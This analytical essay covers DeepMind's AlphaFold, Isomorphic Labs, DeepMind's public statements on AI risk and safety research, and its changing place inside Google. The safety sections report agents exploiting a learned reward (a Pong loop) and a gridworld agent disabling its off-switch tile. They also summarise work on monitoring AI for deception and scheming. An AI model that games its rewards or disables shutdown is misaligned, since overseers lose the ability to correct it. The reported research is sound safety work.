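AlphaFold is very good evidence that AI can solve an important scientific problem, but much weaker evidence that science needs AGI, and almost no evidence of when AGI will arrive. DeepMind's plan was to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. Nobody had solved intelligence in 2020, yet DeepMind completed part of the second step. If anything, this suggests that the steps do not have to come in that order.

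Hassabis replies that AlphaFold grew out of research towards AGI. At Stanford he compared it with AlphaGo, since both use a neural network to narrow down more possibilities than could be checked one by one. This is true, but the resemblance is fairly loose. AlphaGo searched through possible moves and improved by playing against itself. AlphaFold 2 goes directly from its tables to coordinates, and it learned from known structures and its own confident predictions, without reinforcement learning.

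AlphaFold 2 took more from other parts of AI. It uses attention, the mechanism behind the transformer. The researchers also trained the network to fill in hidden parts of the table of sequences, much as others had trained language models to fill in missing words. But the triangles and the rigid pieces are there because proteins are physical objects, and they would be of no use for an unrelated task such as planning a holiday. Hassabis himself calls AlphaFold a "specialized hybrid system", which seems accurate.

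AlphaFold benefited from general progress in machine learning, but DeepMind's work on games contributed less to its design than people usually imply. AlQuraishi did notice that the first AlphaFold's way of predicting distances resembled an idea in DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, but did not know whether one had influenced the other.

A better version of the reply is that AlphaFold depended on the laboratory that built it. DeepMind had experts in both proteins and machine learning, and enough computing power to try many designs and discard most of them. AlQuraishi doubted that the team would have found its simple solution in 2018 without these resources. DeepMind had them because Google had bought it for its work on AI in general. The aim of building AGI may therefore have been necessary for AlphaFold in practice, since it brought in the money and the people. But a government that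 wanted more systems like AlphaFold could fund a similar laboratory without asking it to build AGI.

### Specialised tools and general models

The case for relying on specialised tools is that they already work, experts can test them against known answers, and a program that only predicts protein structures cannot do much else. Their benefits also do not have to wait for AGI, as Hassabis has conceded.

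The main drawback of specialized systems like AlphaFold is the work needed to build each one. AlphaFold took a strong team four years. Hassabis wants twenty AlphaFolds, which at that rate would take one such team eighty years, or twenty teams four years. Many scientific problems are also too small, or have too little data, to justify a team of their own. A general system that could work on proteins, mathematics and materials would be far more useful, even if it were somewhat worse at each.

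In 2020 this was mostly a hope, but general models now do a good deal of scientific work:

- AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to write and revise computer programs, and keeps those that do best on an automatic test.
- The AI co-scientist, from the same year, uses Gemini to propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them for scientists to test.
- A version of Gemini called Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
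- By late 2026, general-purpose models were also designing new proteins and proving mathematical results that had been open for decades.

These results are much better evidence than AlphaFold that AGI may be near, because the same kind of model does all of this work as well as everyday tasks such as answering emails. They also weaken the argument that science only needs specialised tools, since a biologist who would never have had a dedicated program can at least ask a general one.

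It is not always obvious which kind of system deserves the credit, though. In *Daedalus*, Hassabis describes Deep Think as translating Olympiad problems into a formal mathematical language and improving a proof until it is verifiably correct. That description and the paper cited for it seem to better fit AlphaProof, a specialised system for mathematics.

General models have greatly increased the number of problems that AI can tackle, but like AlphaFold, they still do best where somebody can say clearly what counts as success. AlphaEvolve needs a test that a computer can score, and a computer can check a formal proof. Hassabis's standard for true creativity is coming up with a conjecture as good as the Riemann hypothesis, rather than proving one. The co-scientist comes closest because it proposes ideas, but people still have to find out whether they are any good.

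None of these models is AGI by Hassabis's demanding definition. So they support his belief that more general AI helps science more, and also show how much AI can help science before AGI exists.

The work of Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, suggests that the two approaches will be combined. The company has access to some of the best general AI in the world through Alphabet, yet it has built a set of specialised models called IsoDDE. In the hardest tests, on molecules unlike those in its training data, IsoDDE put a small molecule in the right place about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The company also uses AI agents that reason about biology and work with these models. If this is the best arrangement, general AI will do the planning and use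 something like AlphaFold when it needs a protein structure, as a human scientist does.

### Isomorphic's drugs

Hassabis founded Isomorphic in 2021 to build on AlphaFold's success by developing medicines. He told Fortune that knowing a protein's structure is "only one small part" of discovering a drug. Chemists also need a molecule that binds tightly to the protein and has the intended effect. Isomorphic is trying to predict all of this by computer, and Hassabis hopes to cut the discovery stage from years to months, or even weeks.

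The company signed partnership agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis in 2024, for $45 million and $37.5 million upfront, and with Johnson & Johnson in January 2026. It also designs its own drugs, mainly for cancer and immune diseases, and aims to license them to other companies after early trials, according to Fortune (2025).

Human trials have been approaching for some time:

- July 2025: Isomorphic's president at the time, Colin Murdoch, said the company was preparing to dose its first patients and was "staffing up", as Clinical Trials Arena reported.
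- February 2026: Hassabis told Fortune that Isomorphic had about 17 drug programmes. Some cancer drugs were in preclinical tests, and if these went well, the company would start moving towards clinical trials by the end of the year.
- November 2026: Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported "positive preclinical results" and said it was still driving its first programmes "towards clinical trials". It did not say which drug would go first, or when.

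The November statement accompanied a $5 billion investment, which brought the total from three rounds to $7.7 billion. Isomorphic had received the two largest investments in biotechnology that year, according to Jensen's *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (2026). Sovereign AI, a British government fund, joined the smaller one in May. It cited Hassabis's Nobel Prize and the technology behind AlphaFold as reasons for its decision, and said Isomorphic was "compressing decades of pharmaceutical research into years" (Sovereign AI, 2026).

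By November 2026, five years after its founding, Isomorphic had not announced that any patient had received one of its drugs. This is not a failure, since drugs usually take a long time to develop and Isomorphic spent much of those five years building the tools. But it has not published its preclinical data, so nobody outside the company can yet tell whether its molecules are better than those developed elsewhere.

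## Where risk appears in DeepMind's public statements, 2014 to 2026

DeepMind hardly mentioned danger when it announced its results in Go and protein folding, although danger had been part of the news about the company since the week Google bought it.

### The ethics board

In January 2014 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Journalists who wondered why an AI company would ask for one found Legg's 2011 interview on LessWrong. NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* (2014), a summary of a Huffington Post article, quoted his remark that "human extinction will probably occur" and called it "more befitting a ranting survivalist than an award-winning computer scientist". Business Insider went further in *Google Has An Internal Committee To Discuss Its Fears*, saying Legg thought his team's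 advances could be "what finishes off the human race".

Legg had not said that. He later distinguished, in the same interview, between extinction within a year or so of human-level AI and extinction within a million years, and few people would deny that humanity will probably die out eventually. His estimate for the shorter period, if people developed AI badly, was much more alarming, but both articles quoted the vaguer sentence.

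The coverage also made the board look like Legg's idea because his comments were the ones journalists could find, although Suleyman seems to have pushed for it hardest. Legg did not add to those comments, and he told a LessWrong member who asked for a follow-up that DeepMind was not doing any media. He had some reason to be careful, since one machine learning researcher told the news site Re/code that the board smacked of "self-aggrandizement" and that the field was a very long way from needing to worry about the ethics of AI.

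Outsiders learned little about the board after that. 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* took the news from a profile of Hassabis in MIT Technology Review later in 2014. LessWrong's *Book review* quotes Mallaby's account of a meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. If the account is right, the board's best-documented effect was to help a competitor. Hassabis was hoping for a single team without rivals, but Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting and then backed a rival, OpenAI. Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him.

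In January 2016 Hassabis told reporters that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but DeepMind would not name its members. About three years later, Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. One anonymous source said the agreement gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. Another source said all three founders sat on the board.

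The board was formally much stronger than an advisory committee. But its main power was over a technology that did not exist, and nobody has shown that it had any say over the research that might lead to that technology. Because DeepMind's three founders were all members, the board was also better placed to restrain Google than DeepMind.

Hodson also reported that DeepMind wanted to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI, and that some researchers complained of having to battle through layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper. So when DeepMind left danger out of an announcement in those years, it may have been worried about the public's reaction rather than unconcerned about the danger.

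### Safety research and its headlines

Unlike the board, Legg's safety team published papers, so its work is much easier to judge. Its first well-known paper, written with OpenAI, was about how to give a machine a goal that nobody can write down.

Atari games come with a score, but there is no obvious score for scrambling an egg well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by asking people to compare. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to give each moment a reward that fits the person's choices, and the program then learns to earn as much of this predicted reward as possible. The predictor assumes that:

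P(person prefers clip 1) = e<sup>R₁</sup> / (e<sup>R₁</sup> + e<sup>R₂</sup>)

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person chooses clip 1 is about 73%. If the person keeps choosing clip 2, training adjusts the two totals to fit those choices better.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these judgements. But when the researchers stopped giving feedback early in training, a program playing Pong learned to exploit a flaw in the predicted reward by hitting the ball back and forth for ever, neither winning nor losing.

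Christiano and colleagues told other researchers that their work addressed concerns about misalignment between human values and machines' objectives, and cited Bostrom's book on superintelligence. Leike, Martic and Legg presented the same work on DeepMind's website in *Learning through human feedback* (2017). They began with climate change and health care, and warned that getting a goal slightly wrong could lead to "undesirable or even dangerous behaviour", but did not mention AGI. The Register covered the work the next day in *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017). The method later became a standard way of training chatbots, so this safety research also helped make AI more useful and easier to sell.

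Five months later the team released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tests. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) described them as nine small games on a grid like a chessboard. In each game the program receives one score, while a second, hidden score measures whether it achieves the goal safely. In one, the program has to cross a warehouse past a tile that stops it half the time. It can risk being stopped, or go out of its way to press a button that disables the tile. The researchers want it to take the risk, because a machine that disables its own off switch is hard to control.

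The researchers tested two leading programs. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, went straight to the goal. In another game, both programs pushed a box into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. The researchers were not surprised, because neither program was designed to handle these problems.

These tests reached a much wider audience than the first paper, and the alarming language came from the press. The Jakarta Post (2017) reprinted a Bloomberg story that opened with Musk's "apocalyptic fears". The headline of Meyer (2017), *Alphabet's DeepMind Is Using Games*, was about whether AI could "Break Free and Kill Us All". DeepMind's post referred only to "safer general artificial agents". But Jan Leike, the post's lead author, connected the tests with AGI when he spoke to Bloomberg. In an extract on SwissCognitive (2017), he says that understanding safety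 is critical if DeepMind wants to build AGI.

In 2018 the safety team started a blog on Medium. Its first post divided AI safety into specification (giving a system the right goal), robustness (making it cope with surprises) and assurance (being able to monitor and correct it). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which Legg co-wrote, took the idea of learning from human judgements further. People can tell whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but not whether a plan for a national economy is any good. The paper proposed training AI assistants on easier tasks, then using them to help people judge harder ones. Both texts were mainly for researchers, and neither seems to have produced headlines like those of 2017.

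### Signing a statement about extinction

Hassabis had signed public warnings before. In January 2015 he, Legg and Suleyman signed an open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial" from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. In 2017 he endorsed the institute's Asilomar AI Principles, one of which calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". Both documents had many signatories and were not DeepMind announcements.

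In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a much blunter warning, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and Legg signed it, as did Altman, Amodei and many academics. The statement made the worry respectable, but it is poor evidence of how worried any one signatory was, because it gives no probability, date or cause. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

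Legg said of the problem of making powerful AI behave as its makers intend, "I have a feeling this is doable." He told TIME that year there was a 70% chance that he and others would have worked out how to do it by 2028. He also gave even odds of human-level AI by then. If the two were independent, there would be about a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) of reaching the end of 2028 with human-level AI and no solution. They probably aren't independent, because progress on one could help or hurt the other, but even an optimistic forecast like his can leave a large risk.

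Hassabis talked more about institutions. In October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit, he told the Guardian that the world could start with something like the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science. He hoped for a CERN for AI safety after that, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to carry out audits. The British government had also asked leading AI companies to explain their safety policies in seven areas, and Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) covers all seven.

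### The 2025 paper on AGI safety

By 2025 DeepMind was willing to discuss AGI and catastrophe together at length. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, wrote 145 pages on how to avoid "severe harm", meaning harm consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. Legg was one of about thirty co-authors. They describe four ways it could happen:

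- Misuse: a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for example to attack a power grid.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly does something harmful that its developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks: many people, organisations and AI systems interact badly, although no single one of them is at fault.

The paper is mainly about misuse and misalignment. Against misuse, DeepMind would test whether a model could cause severe harm and, if so, restrict who can use it and guard it against theft. Against misalignment, DeepMind would train the AI to have the right goals and, as a second line of defence, limit its access and monitor what it does, as an employer would with an employee who might be a spy.

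Training the AI well requires someone to judge its work, which becomes difficult once the AI is better than its judges. The paper gives the example of a person trying to decide whether a move by AlphaGo is good. One proposed solution, which continues the work of 2018, is to have two copies of the AI point out flaws in each other's answers while a person watches. A footnote cites AlphaFold, whose ability with proteins is far beyond any human's, to suggest that AI could exceed human abilities in ways people would struggle to follow. DeepMind had spent years presenting both programs as reasons for hope, and its safety researchers now used them to show why powerful AI may be hard to supervise.

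Shah and colleagues accept that developers should usually release a technology gradually, watch for problems and fix them. They argue that this is not enough for harm on the largest scale, because there may be no second chance. Scientists on the Manhattan Project similarly had to rule out by calculation that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

Much in the paper depends on its assumption that AI will not improve in sudden large jumps as developers add computing power and research. If that holds, researchers can test their methods on each generation of models before the next arrives. But the paper also treats it as plausible that AI will speed up AI research, so that generations follow one another very quickly. Progress could then be smooth and still leave people almost no time to react. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that AI may have to do more of the safety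 work itself. They leave new risks from superintelligence to later research, a large omission given that Legg had written his thesis on the subject.

DeepMind and Google described the same research differently to different readers:

- Researchers who opened the paper read that existential risks, which "permanently destroy humanity", are clear examples of severe harm.
- Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a post on DeepMind's site with Legg as a co-author, began with how soon AGI might come and the "invaluable tools" it would provide.
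- On its company blog, Google (2025) told readers only that AGI could transform the world and that it was essential to develop it responsibly.

Press coverage restored the alarming part, with Fortune (2025) putting the destruction of humanity in its headline. Fortune also quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who called the paper an "admirable effort" but said much more was needed. He thought people were far closer to building such systems than to understanding how to control them. In Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), Legg said AGI "can and should be regulated".

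That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind in a letter of breaking a promise about safety. As Nolan (2025) reported, Google had pledged at an international summit in 2024 to publish what its models could do and what risks they posed. The lawmakers said it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. The letter was not a neutral audit, because it was published by PauseAI, an activist group that wants to halt work on the most powerful AI. But anyone could check whether Google had published the information with the model, so the dispute is a better test of the company's public commitments than another essay would be.

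### Hassabis's framework and the DeepMind Institute

Between 2024 and 2026 Hassabis remained optimistic about AI but became less optimistic about the conditions in which companies were developing it. In November 2024 he and Manyika wrote that AI posed many technical and ethical challenges, but that "with enough time and care, human ingenuity will solve them". In July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he again expressed faith in human ingenuity, but added that it would work only if people gave themselves enough time, and that "currently, as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that".

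He proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. It would work like this:

1. The body would choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above a threshold would count as "frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer published it for anyone to download.
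2. Developers would at first volunteer these models for testing up to 30 days before release. The body would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safety measures.
3. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.
4. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

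The plan is weakest on the risk that people worried about superintelligence care about most. Hassabis writes that people will need to keep control of systems that improve themselves. But a company could use such a system for its own research long before releasing it, so a test 30 days before release might come too late. A slowdown would help, though an American body could not easily impose one on Chinese developers.

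Hassabis did not mention extinction, and readers unfamiliar with his views could miss how serious a danger he had in mind. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* nevertheless noted "a tinge of nervousness" that it had not found in his similar essays. He was more direct in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), where he described AI-driven cyberattacks as "warning shots". He said that within 18 months, models that no government could control could have the ability to carry out such attacks, along with far graver biological and nuclear abilities.

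Hassabis also had a business reason to want rules. The month before, the American government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic had to negotiate for two and a half weeks to get them released. Any AI company would prefer a procedure it knew in advance. But Hassabis had spent months discussing the plan with officials and rivals, so he had probably begun before the freeze.

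The DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays about AGI, followed on 16 September. Legg is its managing editor, and he, Hassabis and Manyika are its directors. Besides their introduction and Hassabis's framework, its first essays covered economic policy, utopian thinking and the importance of keeping an AI's written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for scheming. According to a disclaimer, none of these pieces should be taken as Google's official view. This gives the writers more freedom, but it also means Google has not committed itself to anything they recommend.

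According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute to debate AGI* (Constantin, 2026), the directors' introduction names "loss of control in future self-improving systems" as a risk. It also uses Hassabis's definition of AGI, not Legg's less demanding one. Legg said Amodei's recent call to slow, but not pause, the release of frontier models was "worth considering".

By then, Legg and Hassabis had come to sound rather alike. In July, Hassabis had written about keeping control of self-improving machines. In September, when the conversation turned to working with China, Legg said that AI would "drive all kinds of advances in science, and science is an international thing" (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*).

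### Twelve public texts

The table below lists announcements of DQN's Atari results, AlphaGo's wins over Fan and Lee, and AlphaFold 2's success at CASP14. It also lists texts that were mainly about AI's risks or safety, named Hassabis or Legg as a signatory or contributor, and reached people outside AI research. The table starts in 2015 because the 2014 news of the ethics board came from reporters rather than DeepMind.

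| Date and text | Speaker | Audience | AGI named? | Purpose given | Catastrophe mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015, open letter on beneficial AI | All three founders, among many others | Researchers and the public | No | An end to disease and poverty | No, only "pitfalls" |
| February 2015, post on DQN | Kumaran and Hassabis | Public | No | Discoveries in climate science, physics and medicine | No |
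| January 2016, post on the win over Fan | Hassabis | Public | No | Climate modelling, complex diseases | No |
| March 2016, post after the Seoul match | DeepMind | Public | Yes, as "a long way" off | Climate change, diagnosis | No |
| 2017, Asilomar AI Principles | Hassabis, among many others | Researchers and the public | No, but superintelligence is | Benefit to all humanity | Yes |
| June 2017, post on human feedback | Leike and colleagues | Public | No | Climate change, health care | No, only "dangerous behaviour" |
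| November 2017, post on gridworlds | Leike and colleagues | Researchers and the public | No | Safer general agents | No |
| November 2020, post on AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind | Public | No | Understanding fundamental scientific problems | No |
| May 2023, statement on extinction | Hassabis and Legg, among many others | Public and governments | No | None | Yes |
| April 2025, paper on AGI safety | Shah and colleagues, including Legg | Researchers | Yes | Better living standards, faster discovery | Yes |
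| July 2026, framework essay | Hassabis | Governments and the public | Yes | Science, medicine, abundance | Nuclear and biological threats and loss of control, but not extinction |
| September 2026, Institute's introduction | Legg, Manyika and Hassabis | Public | Yes | Benefits to society | Biological risks and loss of control |

From 2015 to 2017 DeepMind promised help with climate and disease, and the only mention of catastrophe is in a list of principles that Hassabis signed with many others. The one text from 2018 to 2022 is about science and mentions neither AGI nor danger. Every text from 2023 onwards mentions a grave danger, and the last three also mention AGI. Before 2025, readers could learn from these texts that DeepMind was working towards AGI or that its chief executive thought AI might be catastrophic, but no single text included both.

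The twelve texts illustrate a change but do not measure it. Seven or eight were included because they are about safety, so the number that mention danger means little. The selection rule also leaves out interviews, talks and opinion pieces, including Hassabis and Manyika's 2024 article, which is mostly about science, and a 2026 Davos session with Amodei, which the World Economic Forum (2026) says has been watched many times online.

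The older way of talking also continued. On its About page, Google DeepMind mentions AGI and promises to build AI "safely and responsibly", but does not mention catastrophe. In December 2025 Legg was a guest on DeepMind's podcast, and the description of the episode, *The arrival of AGI* (2025), advertised "extraordinary possibilities for human flourishing".

### Whose warnings were they?

The simplest explanation for the change is that the whole industry began to talk about danger after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. This explanation fits 2023 very well. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected AI researchers, abruptly shortened their forecasts for AGI that year, and Legg told TIME that both had previously thought him "pretty crazy". If DeepMind had kept quiet to avoid alarming people or looking foolish, it now had much less reason to stay quiet.

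But this explains the timing of DeepMind's statements better than it explains the concern behind them. Its founders had asked for the ethics board nine years earlier, and its main line of safety research began in 2017. DeepMind also kept talking about danger after doing so had become less popular. At the Paris AI summit in early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the biggest risk could be missing out. DeepMind published its paper on AGI safety within about two months. Legg said that safety had become "a bad word in a certain political sphere".

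Legg's influence is clearest in the research, where he led the safety team and contributed to all the main papers described here. Those papers, from 2017 to 2025, all address how people can tell a machine what they want and check that it is doing it. He was also persuasive inside the company. By 2023 he had started an internal group for people interested in AGI, with about 600 members, or a quarter of the staff.

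Hassabis's statements are harder to trace to a source. His proposals sound like him, since they usually involve a scientific institution, good measurements and enough time to do the work properly. The ethics board and his signature on the Asilomar principles show that he took up the subject before it became popular. He may have reached these views by himself, but the earliest sign that he worried about superintelligence is his warning to Musk in 2012, when he had already known Legg for three years.

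## Whether the scientific aim governed the company inside Google

Hassabis's speeches about curing diseases are weak evidence of DeepMind's purpose, because he could have given them whatever its researchers were doing. The company's decisions are better evidence, at least where choosing science meant giving up money, staff or control. But from 2014 Google paid most of the bills, so DeepMind could make an expensive decision without Hassabis giving up anything. He may also have been sincere and still had little effect on what Google did.

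### Pure research at Google's expense

When Hassabis sold DeepMind, he turned down more money from Facebook and got some independence from Google. He said in a 2024 documentary that the deal let DeepMind "not deal with products, do pure research". For about eight years this was mostly true. DeepMind's applied division made Google's data centres more efficient and extended the battery life of Android phones, but it created no new businesses. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's cash with letting the scientists do blue-sky research and worry less about revenue.

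According to DeepMind's British accounts, the company took in more than $7.8 billion over the five years to 2024, all of it from other parts of Google that used its technology, and spent over $9.6 billion of Google's capital on operating expenses. The revenue is a poor guide to what outside customers would have paid, because Google was on both sides of these deals. Neither total separates scientific work from product work.

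DeepMind's abandoned work on financial trading is ambiguous evidence that it chose science over profit. In late 2015 DeepMind began talking to BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, about using AI for trading. DeepMind later went ahead alone, with more than 20 researchers and engineers, and in simulations its system sometimes beat the market. According to former employees, Hassabis was more interested in other things and the project fizzled out. That is consistent with his caring more about science than money, but the employees also said that financial markets had proved difficult for the system, and any profit would have gone to Google.

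### The attempt to leave

Hassabis soon wanted more independence than the sale had given him. When Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, he tried to make DeepMind a separate company within the group, as Google's self-driving car unit later became. Alphabet executives, including Ruth Porat, objected that AI was too strategic to let go and that DeepMind had only one customer, Google. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told staff they planned to break away anyway.

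Google ended the negotiations in late April 2021. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal story, Singh (2021) reported in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that DeepMind's leaders had proposed a partial spinout and a legal structure like those nonprofits use. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Two years earlier, Hodson's source had said that all three founders sat on the board overseeing AGI.

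Hassabis had little bargaining power with Google. He had sold DeepMind largely to get Google's computers, and an independent DeepMind would still have needed them. Yet he spent more than five years trying to loosen the control of the company that paid for his research, which is strong evidence that he acted out of conviction.

It is less clear that science was the cause Hassabis believed in. Google was already paying for AlphaFold and would soon let DeepMind give away AlphaFold's predictions, so the research hardly needed a new legal structure. People who knew about the independence talks said Hassabis thought only a DeepMind free of Google's profit motive could make sure AI was developed responsibly. The talks therefore support the risk framing more than the science framing.

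They also fit a simple wish to be in charge. Around 2019, an OpenAI executive proposed over dinner that if either laboratory got close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should work together, so that neither cut corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to carry on alone. He had some reason to distrust OpenAI, because he felt its backers had double-crossed him, but his refusal shows that he would not accept every arrangement that might make AGI safer.

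### The merger and the turn to Gemini

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's management feared for its search business and declared a "code red". In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. In its announcement, Google DeepMind said the two teams would speed up progress towards a world in which "AI helps solve the biggest challenges facing humanity". Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Both descriptions may be accurate, but only the second explains why Google merged the teams within months of ChatGPT's release.

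The merger gave Hassabis authority over all of Google's main AI research, but in return DeepMind lost most of its distance from products. Former employees told the startup news site Sifted that it was unclear how the push for products would affect researchers doing more basic work, and that some would rather leave and start their own companies than wait to find out. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former engineer who said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

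DeepMind also made it harder for its researchers to publish. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to stop competitors benefiting from the research. Researchers also found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing.

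Google had an obvious reason for the embargo, since OpenAI had built ChatGPT on the transformer, whose design Google published in 2017. But other scientists rely on publication to check and use results, so delaying a paper to protect a product puts the product ahead of the science. The embargo covered only some papers, and the reports of it concern generative AI, not biology or physics, so DeepMind seems to have limited openness mainly where publishing had begun to hurt Google's business.

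### Where the staff went

The best figures on staff come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Nolan reported that DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26. Worldwide, it hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two for every one who left in the third quarter of 2026.

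Zeki found that DeepMind was gaining ground in machine learning for science and losing it in language models, the technology behind Gemini. Over a year, 19.2% of the people who left specialised in language or multimodal models, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Zeki calls this a net loss, but it is a loss of share. If two people joined for each one who left, then for every 100 leavers DeepMind would have lost about 19 of these specialists and hired about 31, a gain of 12.

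These figures are evidence against the idea that Google simply replaced scientists with product engineers. But they don't show what people worked on after they arrived, and someone hired as an expert in AI for science could end up working on Gemini.

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team and reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relays the newspaper's view that this was part of an overhaul of the research strategy that had made DeepMind a leading laboratory. Some researchers went to Gemini projects, while others stayed in science or medicine, working on enzyme design, genomics or nuclear fusion, or at Isomorphic Labs.

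Counts of total departures differ. Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 named authors (45%) had left DeepMind, while The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that almost a quarter of the researchers behind AlphaFold had left. The Decoder's figure may cover authors from several papers, and Zeki may have counted people who moved to Isomorphic as having left.

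Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* presents the breakup as less worrying, and includes DeepMind's reply that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. A company that cared about science might well move people on from a problem they had largely solved. It would be more worrying if DeepMind no longer started such projects, but the work on enzymes and fusion suggests it still does.

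### A bad summer

In May 2026 Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, and promised it for June. By August it had missed three release dates. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites engineers who said the trouble had begun a year earlier, when Google concentrated on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals got ahead in coding. On their account, Google fell behind because it focused on the wrong product, and science had little to do with it. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding and said its teams were working on it.

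Google now had much more money at stake than in DeepMind's years of pure research. According to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), Google was on track to spend $190 billion in 2026, and its free cash flow had turned negative. The planned spending was about twenty times the capital DeepMind had used for operating expenses over five years. Spending on this scale would probably have made Google less patient with whoever ran its AI laboratory, regardless of how it viewed scientific work such as protein folding.

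In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper left for Anthropic within a day or two, after nearly nine years at DeepMind. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* quotes Jumper as saying that Hassabis "took a real chance" by letting him lead the AlphaFold team six months after his PhD. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him to Anthropic. David Silver, who had led AlphaGo, had left earlier in the year to start his own company, Ineffable Intelligence.

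Most of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined other companies that make AI products, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. This makes it less likely that the scientists left because DeepMind had given up on science. Staff also mentioned higher pay, shares in companies about to go public, exhaustion and the frustration of being behind. One engineer had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time.

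Others objected to an April deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against it, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned. Google denied that employees were leaving in large numbers over the deal. It told Axios that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year before, and that over 90% of people it offered AI jobs accepted.

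### Hassabis gives up the job

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and nobody replaced him as chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the researchers behind DQN, took over running the laboratory day to day as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai.

Pichai and Hassabis both presented the changes as a way to do more for AGI and science. Pichai wrote that Google had to speed up its work on models and products and also shape the future of AGI and science, and that the changes would let it do both. He and Hassabis had long been discussing a role that would give Hassabis time for the second task. Hassabis wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture" and would put more effort into Isomorphic.

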